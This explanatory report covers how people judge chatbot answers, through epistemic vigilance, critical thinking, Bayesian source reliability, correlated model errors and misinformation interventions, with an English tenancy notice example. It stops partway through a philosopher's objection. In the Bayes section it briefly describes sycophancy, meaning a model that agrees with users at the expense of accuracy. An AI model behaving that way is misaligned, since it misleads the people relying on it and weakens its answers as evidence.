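# Epistemic vigilance and critical thinking in the use of generative AI

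## Vigilance and critical thinking defined

People use epistemic vigilance and critical thinking to avoid believing falsehoods. Epistemic vigilance, a term from cognitive science, refers to the mental mechanisms that guard people against misinformation from others. Critical thinking, a term from philosophy and education, refers to the deliberate, reasoned assessment of claims, evidence and arguments. Both apply when someone has to decide what to do with a reply from a chatbot, a conversational system built on a language model.

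Suppose a private landlord in England announces a plan to sell a tenant's flat in the autumn of 2026. The tenant asks a chatbot how much notice the landlord must give, and it gives a short, clear answer of at least two months, under section 21 of the Housing Act 1988. Nothing in the answer looks wrong, because the Act exists and for decades section 21 let private landlords end an ordinary tenancy on two months' notice without giving a reason.

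Since 1 May 2026, the Renters' Rights Act has required a landlord who wants to evict a tenant to have a valid reason, known as a ground for possession, and to state it in a "section 8 notice". According to the British government's guide for tenants, *Assured periodic tenancies*, the minimum notice is usually at least two months and can be as much as four. The government's guidance for landlords, *Grounds for possession*, lists four months if the landlord wants to sell or move in, four weeks for rent arrears, and two weeks for most other breaches of the tenancy terms. So this tenant has four months, and the landlord has to go to court if the tenant hasn't left by then. Anyone who believed the chatbot might start packing two months too soon. A tenant in arrears who got the same reply would count on two months when the law gives four weeks.

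The tenant's exchange is invented, but the error is plausible. *AI tools provide inconsistent rental property advice* (Loc, 2026) reports a small test in which the estate agency 1st Avenue asked three AI systems what to look for when renting a flat. Claude's reply included the new rule that rolling tenancies had replaced fixed terms in England from 1 May. Google AI Mode and ChatGPT both advised looking for a break clause, which lets one side end a fixed tenancy early. ChatGPT also described its advice as UK-wide, although the new rules apply only in England. The test used one question from one estate agency, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen.

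### Epistemic vigilance

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) give the standard account in *Epistemic Vigilance*. They claim that humans have a suite of cognitive mechanisms "targeted at the risk of being misinformed by others". Some of these mechanisms evaluate the source's competence and honesty, while others check whether the content fits what the listener already believes.

They expect such mechanisms because speakers and listeners have different interests. Listeners want true and relevant information, while speakers want to produce some effect on them and do best by choosing whatever words will produce it, true or false. If speakers only made honest mistakes, listeners could benefit even from trusting them blindly, because other people are wrong about as often as we are and know things we don't. But speakers can also deceive, and a listener with no guard at all is easy to exploit.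 Since people still talk to each other constantly and keep benefiting from it, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners must be adjusting their trust well enough to gain on average, and that this ability evolved together with human communication.

That argument rests on plausibility, and they acknowledge that several of their assumptions are "rather speculative". The evidence they review from child development is more solid, and it comes from children whom nobody has taught to evaluate sources. At 16 months, children notice when someone uses a familiar word wrongly. By the age of two, they often try to correct statements they think are false. Three-year-olds, given a choice of informants, seem to prefer those who are competent and benevolent.

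Sperber and colleagues write that vigilance "is the opposite of blind trust", and they distinguish it from distrust. They are arguing against the view that people believe what they hear by default and examine it only when they have a special reason. That view has a long history in philosophy and some support in psychology. The best-known evidence for it comes from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues, who showed participants sentences about supposed words of the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that the sentence was true or false. When a distraction interfered with the signal "false", participants tended to remember the sentence as true, as if they had accepted it first and needed a further step to reject it.

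But participants could infer nothing from learning that a Monishna is not a star. When Uri Hasson and colleagues later used sentences that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", participants no longer accepted them automatically. Also, if people become critical only when circumstances call for it, they must have some way of detecting those circumstances, which is already a form of vigilance. This second objection seems stronger because it doesn't depend on the results of any particular experiment.

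They compare trust in conversation to trust on a crowded street. Many people pass close by, and any of them might bump into a walker, by accident or on purpose, yet the walker sets out without hesitation. Walkers pay attention themselves instead of relying on everyone else to avoid them. They follow the paths of the people around them, mostly without being aware of it, and look harder when somebody seems absent-minded or aggressive. On this account, trust in both settings rests on this low-level watching, which everybody does.

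Belief by itself is therefore no sign of failed vigilance. A person can accept nearly everything colleagues say in a day and remain fully vigilant, provided that something odd would have made them stop. Likewise, the tenant's acceptance of the chatbot's answer shows only that nothing in it raised suspicion, not that the tenant wasn't vigilant.

Epistemic vigilance is largely automatic, in that most of it runs without effort or intention. To understand a sentence, a listener has to call up some related beliefs, and Sperber and colleagues propose that the listener notices a clash between those beliefs and the message as a by-product. Deciding whether to give up the belief or one's confidence in the speaker typically takes conscious thought.

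In 2010, Sperber and colleagues remarked that people rely on Google's ranking of web pages while knowing little about how Google produces it. They thought this reliance was not wholly blind. People had adopted Google because they saw it work, and they treated a high rank as a reason to look at a page first, after which they could judge the page itself. Sperber and colleagues could not have addressed how far this holds for a system that returns one finished answer.

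### Critical thinking

Robert Ennis, a philosopher of education, gave the definition of critical thinking that textbooks quote most. *The Nature of Critical Thinking* (Ennis, 2011) defines it as "reasonable and reflective" thinking aimed at deciding what to believe or do. Ennis divides it into dispositions and abilities. The dispositions include caring that one's beliefs are true and endorsing a position only as far as the available information justifies it. The abilities include analysing arguments, judging deductions, defining terms and spotting unstated assumptions.

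The fourth ability on his list is judging the credibility of a source, for which he offers eight criteria: expertise, lack of a conflict of interest, agreement with other sources, reputation, use of established procedures, a known risk to the source's reputation if it is wrong, the ability to give reasons, and careful habits. He does not treat any of them as necessary for a source to be credible.

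The other standard definition of critical thinking came from a panel of experts. In December 1987 a committee of the American Philosophical Association asked Peter Facione to find out what specialists meant by the term. He used the Delphi method, in which experts answer successive rounds of written questions, read one another's anonymised replies, and revise their views. Forty-six people took part, about half of them philosophers. *Critical Thinking* (Facione, 1990) reports that the panel defined it as "purposeful, self-regulatory judgment" that results in interpretation, analysis, evaluation and inference, together with an explanation of the considerations behind the judgment. The panel included in evaluation the ability to recognise what makes a person a credible witness to an event or a credible authority on a topic.

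Nearly two thirds of the panel held that the term covers certain attitudes, such as inquisitiveness and fair-mindedness, as well as skills, while about a third thought it covers skills alone. The experts also recognized that they were describing an ideal and that perhaps nobody is fully adept at all of it. Reports that chatbot users "fail to think critically" therefore describe something that, by the Delphi standard, everyone does some of the time.

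Some researchers who study AI use define critical thinking differently from Ennis and the Delphi panel. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work. They took their definition from Benjamin Bloom's taxonomy of learning objectives: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. They chose it partly because six simple headings suit a questionnaire, and they acknowledge that the definition is contested. It is broad enough to include recalling an idea, which neither Ennis nor the Delphi panel would count as critical thinking on its own. Findings that rest on different definitions are therefore hard to combine.

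Two other proposals rest on the view that the older definitions do not fit AI well enough. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) adds verification as a separate component because users cannot inspect the premises, evidence or inferences behind an AI output. This is a good reason, but verification is not entirely new, since Ennis's criteria already included agreement with other sources and the Delphi list already included planning a search for missing evidence. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines critical thinking as the assessment of arguments, usually one claim or line of reasoning at a time, and proposes a separate "epistemic literacy" for wider decisions such as when to use a generative tool at all. This is a narrow reading of the older term, because Ennis's definition also covers deciding what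 to do, which would include deciding whether to ask a chatbot about one's tenancy.

Both traditions include judging sources. They differ mainly in that vigilance is a response to being told something and mostly operates without a decision to start, whereas critical thinking is deliberate and applies to any claim, including a conclusion the thinker reached alone. The tenant's vigilance starts as soon as the tenant reads the answer, and critical thinking begins if the tenant stops to ask whether the answer is right.

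### Two senses of "vigilance"

Since chatbots came into wide use, writers on AI and education have given the phrase "epistemic vigilance" a second meaning. Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, describe it as "a sustained readiness to evaluate genAI outputs rather than adopt them". *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) applies the term to undergraduates who tested ChatGPT with questions meant to verify it, and recommends that designers support the practice, for instance by having the system offer sources to check. Kurmanbayeva, Tanabayeva and colleagues (2026), in *The Pseudo-Confidence Paradox*, write that the user "must learn" to recognise when the form of an answer creates trust faster than its grounds warrant. They cite Sperber and colleagues, who claimed in 2010 that people have mechanisms for epistemic vigilance, whereas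 much of the newer writing treats vigilance as a good habit that people ought to acquire and that many lack.

In *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, Kubsch (2026) tries to combine vigilance and critical thinking. He distinguishes between a check that readers cannot switch off, which compares every incoming message with what they know, and a disposition to heed that check when it signals a problem. Readers may feel pressure to ignore the signal when an answer is confident and well written. Kubsch argues that people already have the check and that education should build the disposition. The distinction is useful vocabulary, but as psychology it is still partly a proposal. Experiments have found evidence of the automatic check, because people read more slowly when a claim contradicts what they know, but Kubsch acknowledges that no existing instrument measures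 whether readers heed it.

The ambiguity has practical effects. Suppose a researcher finds that users of a chatbot "lack epistemic vigilance". In the newer sense, this means that they do not check, and the obvious remedy is to teach them to. In the original sense, it means that a mechanism they have did not respond, perhaps because nothing in the answer triggered it, and teaching them the value of checking might not fix that. Questionnaires can be used to ask people about their habits, but they are a poor way to study a process that people do not notice in themselves. This report uses "epistemic vigilance" in the original sense, for the mechanisms, unless otherwise stated.

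### How a chatbot produces an answer

The mechanisms in question evolved for human speakers, so it helps to know what is on the other side of the conversation. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one, usually from among the more probable, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. An answer of 200 tokens takes 200 such rounds. If *q* is the user's question and *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product with one factor for each round:

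P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ | *q*) = P(*w*₁ | *q*) × P(*w*₂ | *q*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *q*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

The probabilities come from training, in which developers run the model over an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. For decades, English writing about tenancies has put "notice" close to "two months" and "section 21". A model trained on that writing will tend to give those words a high probability after a question like the tenant's, and a change in the law does not by itself alter the model's internal numbers.

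A model with only this training continues text, which is not the same as answering questions, so developers train it further using rewards. In one common method, human raters compare several answers to the same question and mark the best one. A second model learns to predict the raters' choices, and the chatbot is trained to produce answers that this model scores highly. Other rewards come from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests or whether the answer to a mathematical problem is correct. A program that fails its tests gets no reward, however good it looks, whereas raters can reward accuracy only as far as they can recognise it.

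Many products also search the web. The model writes a search query, software runs it and inserts extracts from the pages it finds into the text, and the model continues from there. Its probabilities now depend on those extracts as well as on its training. This could help the tenant a great deal if the search finds the right page, but it might find an old one. Even an official page can mislead. The February 2026 version of *Grounds for possession* describes the new rules as law that will apply from May, and refers readers elsewhere for the rules in force at the time.

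Kurmanbayeva and colleagues describe language models as optimised to continue text plausibly, not to guarantee truth, and *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* uses the phrase "statistical pattern completion". Both descriptions fit the first stage of training well but the finished product less well, because rewards for correct results push a model towards truth in subjects where a computer can check the result, and search can bring in facts newer than the training text. A computer cannot check an answer about notice periods in this way, so unless a search finds the current rule and the model's answer follows it, nothing in the process has compared the answer the tenant receives with the law in force.

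## How strongly to believe what a source says

Belief comes in degrees, so the tenant can think the chatbot's answer is 60% or 95% likely to be right. To judge whether someone trusts a source too much or too little, we need a standard for how much its answer should change their degree of belief. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability.

### Bayes' rule and a simple model of a source

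The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a belief of 30% means odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. New evidence multiplies the odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 gives no reason to change the belief. So good writing supports a claim only if true answers tend to be better written than false ones.

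When the evidence is a source's "yes", the listener needs some way of estimating the ratio. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple one in 2003, which Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, set out and compare with a rival. With probability *r* the source tracks the truth, answering yes if the claim is true and no if it is false. Otherwise it answers at random, saying yes with probability *a* whatever the facts are. If the claim is true, a "yes" can come from tracking the truth or from luck, with total probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*a*. If the claim is false, it can come only from luck, with probability (1 − *r*)*a*. So:

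likelihood ratio of a "yes" = (*r* + (1 − *r*)*a*) / ((1 − *r*)*a*)

Suppose a friend tells the tenant that a landlord who wants to sell must now give four months' notice. The tenant remembers two months and thinks the friend is only 30% likely to be right. The tenant asks a chatbot, which says the claim is true. Take *r* as 0.6 and *a* as 0.5 (all these figures are invented). The chatbot would say yes with probability 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false, so its answer multiplies the odds by 4, from 0.43 to 1.71. This raises the tenant's belief from 30% to 63%. The tenant should now think the four-month rule more likely than not, but shouldn't plan a move around it.

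The result depends heavily on *a*. If a source that doesn't know the answer says yes 90% of the time, the ratio falls to 2.7 and the tenant ends up 53% confident. If it says yes only 10% of the time, the ratio is 16 and the tenant ends up 87% confident. Agreement is weak evidence from a source that agrees with most of what people tell it. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy, therefore makes a "yes" weaker evidence even if the model knows just as much.

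The answer should also change how much the tenant trusts the chatbot. The probability that the chatbot tracks the truth drops from 60% to 47%, because the tenant thought a truth-tracking source only 30% likely to say yes, and a random one 50% likely. If the tenant had thought a truth-tracking source 70% likely to say yes, the same answer would have raised the probability to 68%. It is reasonable to trust a source less when it says something surprising, since it may well be unreliable. But a listener whose beliefs are wrong will also lose trust in the sources that could correct them.

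Merdes and colleagues contrast judging a source by how well what it says fits the listener's expectations, as above, with judging it by comparing its past answers with what turned out to be true. They simulated listeners who use the first method and concluded that neither Bovens and Hartmann's model nor its rival explains how to establish a source's reliability from scratch. If someone has a record of the source's answers checked against the facts, that is a much better basis for *r*.

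Real sources are neither perfect truth-tellers nor coin tosses, but Bovens and Hartmann meant the mixture to describe the listener's uncertainty about a source. It does this well enough for one answer, but less well for several answers from the same source. If a chatbot answers yes, then no, then yes to the same question, it can't be a perfect truth-teller, so *r* falls to zero and the listener's belief goes back to where it started. The model then treats the chatbot as a coin toss, even if it is right nine times in ten. Erik Olsson's rival model avoids this by letting the listener consider every degree of reliability, from always right through pure chance to always wrong.

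Both models also leave out sources that mislead by choosing which truths to tell. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an investigator, paid by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. In the paper's simulations, listeners who considered what else the speaker could have said came closer to the truth than listeners who assumed the speaker was being helpful, though they took longer.

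### Second opinions

If the tenant asks a second source, equally good and independent of the first, and it also says yes, the odds go up fourfold again, to 6.9, and the belief reaches 87%.

*Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* defines sources as independent when each one's report depends only on the fact it is about, not on what the other sources report. Two chatbots that ran a web search and found the same page do not meet this condition. If both repeat the page faithfully, the second will give the same answer as the first whether or not the page is right. The second "yes" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the tenant's confidence should stay at 63%.

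Most cases fall somewhere between these two. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a standard formula for numerical estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution, are equally large on average and have a correlation of *ρ* with one another. Together, *k* such estimates are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. They also worked out a case with yes-or-no reports, each of them right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three independent reports when their errors were unrelated, 1.7 when the correlation was 0.3, 1.3 when it was 0.6, and one when they were copies.

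Different chatbots tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people to between 1.9 and 2.5. These figures are rough because errors in probability forecasts don't follow a normal distribution.

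*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that two models both got wrong. The models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one set of test results and 42% in another, at least about double the baseline rates. More accurate models had more errors in common. The models in both studies are now old, but this finding gives no reason to expect newer ones to make more independent errors.

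People often fail to consider whether several articles rely on the same source. According to a review of research on social media, *Adherence to Misinformation on Social Media Through Socio-Cognitive and Group-Based Processes* (2022), readers find a point about as credible when five articles cite the same source as when they each cite a different one. This happened even when researchers asked participants to reason about whether the number of original sources mattered.

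Readers can also discount reports too much. Shao and colleagues gave language models sets of reports and told them to count each source only once. In all 744 cases where the reports shared a source label but their errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly, and doing so moved their answers further from the correct probability. Two articles in the same newspaper are stronger evidence than one if each reporter did their own research.

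### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between how strongly someone believes claims and how often those claims turn out to be true. Of the claims that a well-calibrated reader thinks are 63% likely, about 63% are true. The outcome of one such claim can't show whether 63% was the right level of confidence, but the outcomes of many can.

Discrimination is the ability to believe true claims more strongly than false ones, and a reader can have it without calibration, or the reverse. If half the claims in a set are true, a reader who thinks each one is 50% likely is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the true claims from the false ones. A reader who thinks each true claim is 99% likely and each false one 90% likely separates them perfectly but is far too sure of the false ones.

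Psychologists measure discrimination with signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, as the psychologist Tom Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation*. On this theory, every claim strikes the reader as more or less plausible, true claims tend to seem more plausible than false ones, and the reader accepts whatever lies above some threshold. The share of true claims the reader accepts is the hit rate, and the share of false claims is the false-alarm rate. Discrimination, written *d*′, is the distance between the average true claim and the average false claim, in standard deviations:

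*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve.

Suppose a reader accepts 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones. After a warning that much of what people read is false, the same reader accepts 75% of the true claims and 36% of the false ones. Acceptance of false claims has fallen by 24 points because the reader has raised the threshold for accepting any claim. The reader is no better at telling true from false, since *d*′ is about 1.03 both before and after the warning.

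Whether a higher threshold helps depends on how many of the claims are false. If half of 200 claims are false, this reader misjudges 70 claims before the warning and 61 after it. If only 20 are false, mistakes rise from 30 to about 52, because the reader now rejects many more true claims. A warning that helps people on a test made up largely of false claims could harm them when most of what they read is true.

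### Warnings and training

Psychologists and political scientists have tested many ways of protecting people from misinformation, mostly with news headlines. Experiments with users of AI are a separate and newer literature. Some of these methods for protecting people do little except raise the threshold for belief. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, asked American participants to rate the accuracy of six false political headlines and three true ones on a four-point scale. A general warning about misleading articles lowered the average rating by 0.08 points for false headlines and 0.12 points for true ones.

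Tags on particular headlines worked much better than general warnings. The tag "Rated false by Snopes.com and PolitiFact" lowered the tagged headline's rating by 0.34 points and the share of people who accepted it from 29% to 16%. The tags had no measurable effect on belief in true headlines. We would expect this from Bayes' rule, because a tag is evidence about one claim, whereas a general warning applies equally to all of them.

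Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, nearly all of these interventions lowered belief in both false and true claims. The effects in Hong Kong were not statistically significant, and those in the United States had disappeared a week later.

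An expert statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, suggests that such scepticism may be partly an artefact of study design, for instance where false items outnumber true ones. That could be part of the explanation, but it can't easily account for Clayton and colleagues' result, because the participants who got no warning saw the same mix of headlines.

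Researchers disagree more about "inoculation", which means showing people misinformation techniques in advance so that they recognise them later. In *Bad News*, the best-known game of this kind, players spread misinformation themselves to win followers. Early studies found that players rated false headlines lower afterwards. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. They plotted hit rates against false-alarm rates at every possible threshold to separate discrimination from general scepticism. Where the true and false items were comparable, players had become more inclined to call everything false but no better at telling the two apart.

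Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, then applied signal detection to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and reached the opposite conclusion. Both games and videos improved discrimination without making participants more sceptical in general. Stafford finds this fairly persuasive but points out that the experiments all come from one extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to spot, they are much weaker evidence than 33 independent studies would be, as with the two chatbots that found the same web page.

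*Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) followed up a study of 1,002 people in India in which *Bad News had improved discrimination*. Everyone in that study saw one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set might simply have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues tested 150 Indian participants, half of whom saw the sets in the reverse order, and found no significant change in discrimination or scepticism. Their sample was too small to rule out a small improvement, which would also fit Simchon and colleagues' result. Two members of Seabrooke's team also wrote the 2023 critique, so the sceptics' studies are not fully independent of each other either.

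Other evidence suggests that people can become better judges of credibility. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* combined 42 studies and found that inoculation made misinformation seem less credible (by 0.36 standard deviations) and real information seem more credible (by 0.20), which a higher threshold for belief could not do alone. *Combating misinformation* tested nine methods on 33,233 Americans under identical conditions, and many improved people's ability to tell true headlines from false or misleading ones.

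In *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news*, literacy tips lowered belief in both mainstream and false headlines, but more so for false ones. The gap in belief widened by 26.5% in the United States and 17.5% among educated Indians, but the tips had no effect in a largely rural part of northern India. This result is less secure because Higham has shown that comparing average ratings in this way can make a change in people's threshold for believing headlines look like a better ability to tell true ones from false ones.

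Teaching people to investigate sources also helps them, on average, to assess credibility. In *Judging a text by its author*, Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025) combined 64 controlled studies and found an average improvement of 0.42 standard deviations. The largest gains came from "lateral reading", in which readers leave a web page to look up whoever produced it on other sites. The results varied so widely that a new study could plausibly find anything from a slight harm to a large benefit.

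Making people more suspicious is probably the wrong aim. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined experiments with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news, and they erred more often by doubting true news than by believing false news. We can't tell from this whether people who ask a chatbot for help also err toward doubt, because participants in news experiments may expect to be tested on fakes.

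### When to check

Verification means checking a claim against evidence that does not depend on the source that made it. It takes time and sometimes money, so nobody can verify everything. A simple rule is to check when

chance of error × avoidable loss > cost of checking

Suppose a chatbot tells a traveller that a ticket is refundable, there is a 5% chance that it is wrong, and checking with the seller would take $5 worth of time. Checking is worth it if the traveller could lose more than $100, because the expected loss is then more than $5. The expected loss is $20 on a $400 ticket but only $2 on a $40 ticket, so only the first is worth checking.

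The value of checking a claim depends on the stakes and on how much of the possible loss the check would prevent. If the check would catch only half of the errors, only half of the loss counts. A second chatbot that draws on the same page would catch almost none, so consulting it is a waste even if it takes almost no effort. Sperber and colleagues similarly argue that whether vigilance about other people's competence is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes and how reliable it is.

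The rule also requires a calibrated estimate of the chance of error. A traveller who thought the chatbot was wrong only 1% of the time would put the expected loss on the $400 ticket at $4 and skip a check that was worth making. Checking a few answers even when the stakes are low can improve the estimate, because each check adds to the record of how often the source is right. Checking is clearly worthwhile for the tenant, because 63% belief leaves a 37% chance of error, a mistake about notice could mean paying rent on two homes, and the government's guidance is free to read.

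### Deferring to a more accurate system

If the system is accurate enough, a calibrated user will usually accept what it says, even against their own judgement. Suppose a chatbot answers a series of yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes. It is right 90% of the time, a user working alone is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The chatbot will be right and the user wrong on 27% of the questions, and the reverse will be true on 7%. They will therefore disagree on 34% of the questions, and the chatbot will be right in about 79% of those disagreements. A user who always followed the chatbot would get 90% of the questions right, and one who overruled it whenever they disagreed would get 70%.

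The user's own opinion is still evidence, because disagreement lowers the chance that the chatbot is right from 90% to 79%, and agreement raises it to 95%. Disagreement therefore roughly doubles the chance of error, which may make a check worthwhile. But a user who accepts nearly everything from such a system is not necessarily gullible. To find out whether people trust a system too much, researchers have to compare how often people accept its right answers with how often they accept its wrong ones.

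All this depends on using the accuracy figure for the kind of question being asked. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time overall might be right 98% of the time on nine tenths of the questions people ask and 68% of the time on the rest. If questions about recent changes in the law fall into the second group, a tenant who relies on the overall score will put the chance of error at 5% when it is 32%. Merdes and colleagues note that it is often impossible to know how likely a source is to be right in a specific case, because we have no history with it or don't know its expertise on the question.

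In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) show that a model's performance can depend heavily on the type of question. They tested 15 models, without web access, on 1,042 questions about Colombian law. The best model answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. When the models had to answer in their own words, as a chatbot normally does, none scored above 0.45 for factual correctness on a scale from 0 to 1. The two scores measure different things and are not directly comparable, but a user who took 90.5% as the chance that a written answer was right would be badly misled.

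The models that did best on multiple choice also tended to do best on written answers, so a multiple-choice score is useful for choosing between models. But reliability varied from one area of law to another. The tenant needs to know how often the chatbot is right about English tenancy rules that changed this year, and a score for law in general is a poor guide to that.

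## Judging the source, and why chatbots are hard to judge

The tenant has no record of how often chatbots are right about this year's tenancy rules. People usually have no such record for human speakers either, such as a neighbour or a letting agent talking about housing law. Source vigilance, the part of epistemic vigilance concerned with the speaker, therefore depends on signs that the speaker knows the subject and means well.

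### Competence and benevolence

Sperber and colleagues argue that a reliable informant must be competent, with genuine information on the topic, and benevolent, with the intention of sharing it with this listener. An informant can meet one condition and not the other. A kind neighbour may give a tenant the old notice period without knowing it has changed, while a landlord who knows the new one may misstate it to get the tenant out sooner. A speaker who means no harm but doesn't care whether a statement is true also fails the benevolence condition.

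A careful listener would therefore ask whether the speaker knows the topic and whether the speaker stands to gain if the listener believes a falsehood. The answers change with the topic, the audience and the circumstances. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, people can generally trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one.

Such precise judgements take effort, and people often settle for a general impression that someone is trustworthy, which they form very quickly. Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov showed people photographs of faces, either for a tenth of a second or with no time limit. Ratings of trustworthiness under the two conditions correlated at 0.73, slightly higher than the 0.69 for attractiveness, which a photograph can show. The correlation for competence was 0.52. A longer look therefore changes the impression little, but this doesn't show that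 the impression is accurate.

Sperber and colleagues suggest that general impressions of someone's trustworthiness may still have some basis. Some people may decide that a reputation for honesty is worth more to them than the occasional profitable lie, and so be honest in nearly every situation. But Sperber and colleagues also mention a large body of social psychology research suggesting that behaviour depends more on the situation than on character. If that is right, someone who judges Joan to be "a trustworthy person" will be misled when she is selling a print and can gain by lying.

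### Evidence from children

Some of the best evidence for source vigilance comes from preschool children. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the classic experiment, in which a child watches two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always wrongly. Each person then offers a name for a new object, and the child tends to accept the name from the person who was right before. Children can also choose the right person for a task. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe an experiment in which children met one person who was good at naming toys and another who was good at fixing them. The children went to the first to learn what a toy was called and to the second to have it repaired.

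*The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) reports three studies of how children judge a speaker's honesty. In the first, three-year-olds preferred information from a kind puppet to information from a mean one. In the second, an adult told the children that a puppet was a liar. Three-year-olds tended to believe it anyway, and children did not understand that what it said was false until they were four. In the third, the children learned only that a puppet was mean and didn't want them to find a sweet. At around four, children began to work out that the puppet would mislead them, and they kept improving until about six. Mascaro and Sperber conclude that preferring kind speakers, understanding that a lie is false and recognising an intention to deceive are separate abilities that develop at different times.

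Competence and benevolence can conflict, for instance when one informant is knowledgeable but unpleasant and the other is nice but knows less. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) is a meta-analysis of 88 experiments with children aged three to six. In such cases, three-year-olds did not prefer the knowledgeable informant, whereas children aged four and over consistently did.

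Even then, niceness still affects judgements of knowledge. Hermes and colleagues note that young children expect nice people to be clever. In *Epistemic or interpersonal?*, an experiment with 134 children, meanness weakened five-year-olds' trust in what an informant knew, while seven-year-olds judged knowledge separately from meanness. Children also favour informative speakers. In *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, one character said only tautologies, which are always true, and another made informative statements that the children could not check. By the age of five, children consistently preferred to learn from the second character. This preference is sensible if people mostly speak about what they know, but it would also favour a chatbot that can say something specific about almost any subject.

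### Detecting lies

In these experiments the children either saw who was wrong or heard in advance who was mean. Adults often have to judge a stranger's honesty without such help, and they do it badly. *In their own words*, an article on victims of fraud, summarises a meta-analysis of 206 studies in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths in real time. They were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Since they called 47% of lies and 39% of truths lies, the likelihood ratio when one of them thinks somebody is lying is about 1.2. That should raise a 50% estimate that the person is lying to 55%. The ability is weak but real, because the results differ from chance by far more than luck could explain, as *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical* points out.

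People are bad at detecting lies partly because liars' behaviour gives them few clues. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of respondents said that liars look away. Michaelian (2013), in *The Evolution of Testimony*, cites a review of 46 studies of gaze. Five found that liars look away more often than truth-tellers, six found that they do so less often, and 35 found no relationship. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit*, a 2020 review, concludes that decades of work have found no reliable non-verbal sign of lying. Michaelian favours the communication researcher Timothy Levine's explanation that most liars give nothing away and a few are so transparent that almost everyone catches them. This would explain why people differ so little in how well they detect lies, and why neither training nor police experience helps much.

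### Michaelian's objection

The philosopher Michaelian uses this record against the theory of epistemic vigilance. If listeners rarely notice lies, he argues, their vigilance can't be the main reason why most of what people tell each other is reliable. He credits speakers' honesty instead. A liar has to invent a consistent story, suppress the truth and monitor both their own behaviour and the listener's. Most people also feel bad about lying, and liars who get caught may lose their reputation. He thinks these deterrents keep lies rare enough that believing people by default is a good policy, and listeners need to become suspicious only when somebody behaves strangely.

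He is not persuaded by the experiments with children. They show that children distrust a puppet once they know it is mean or a liar, but not that children can find this out for themselves.

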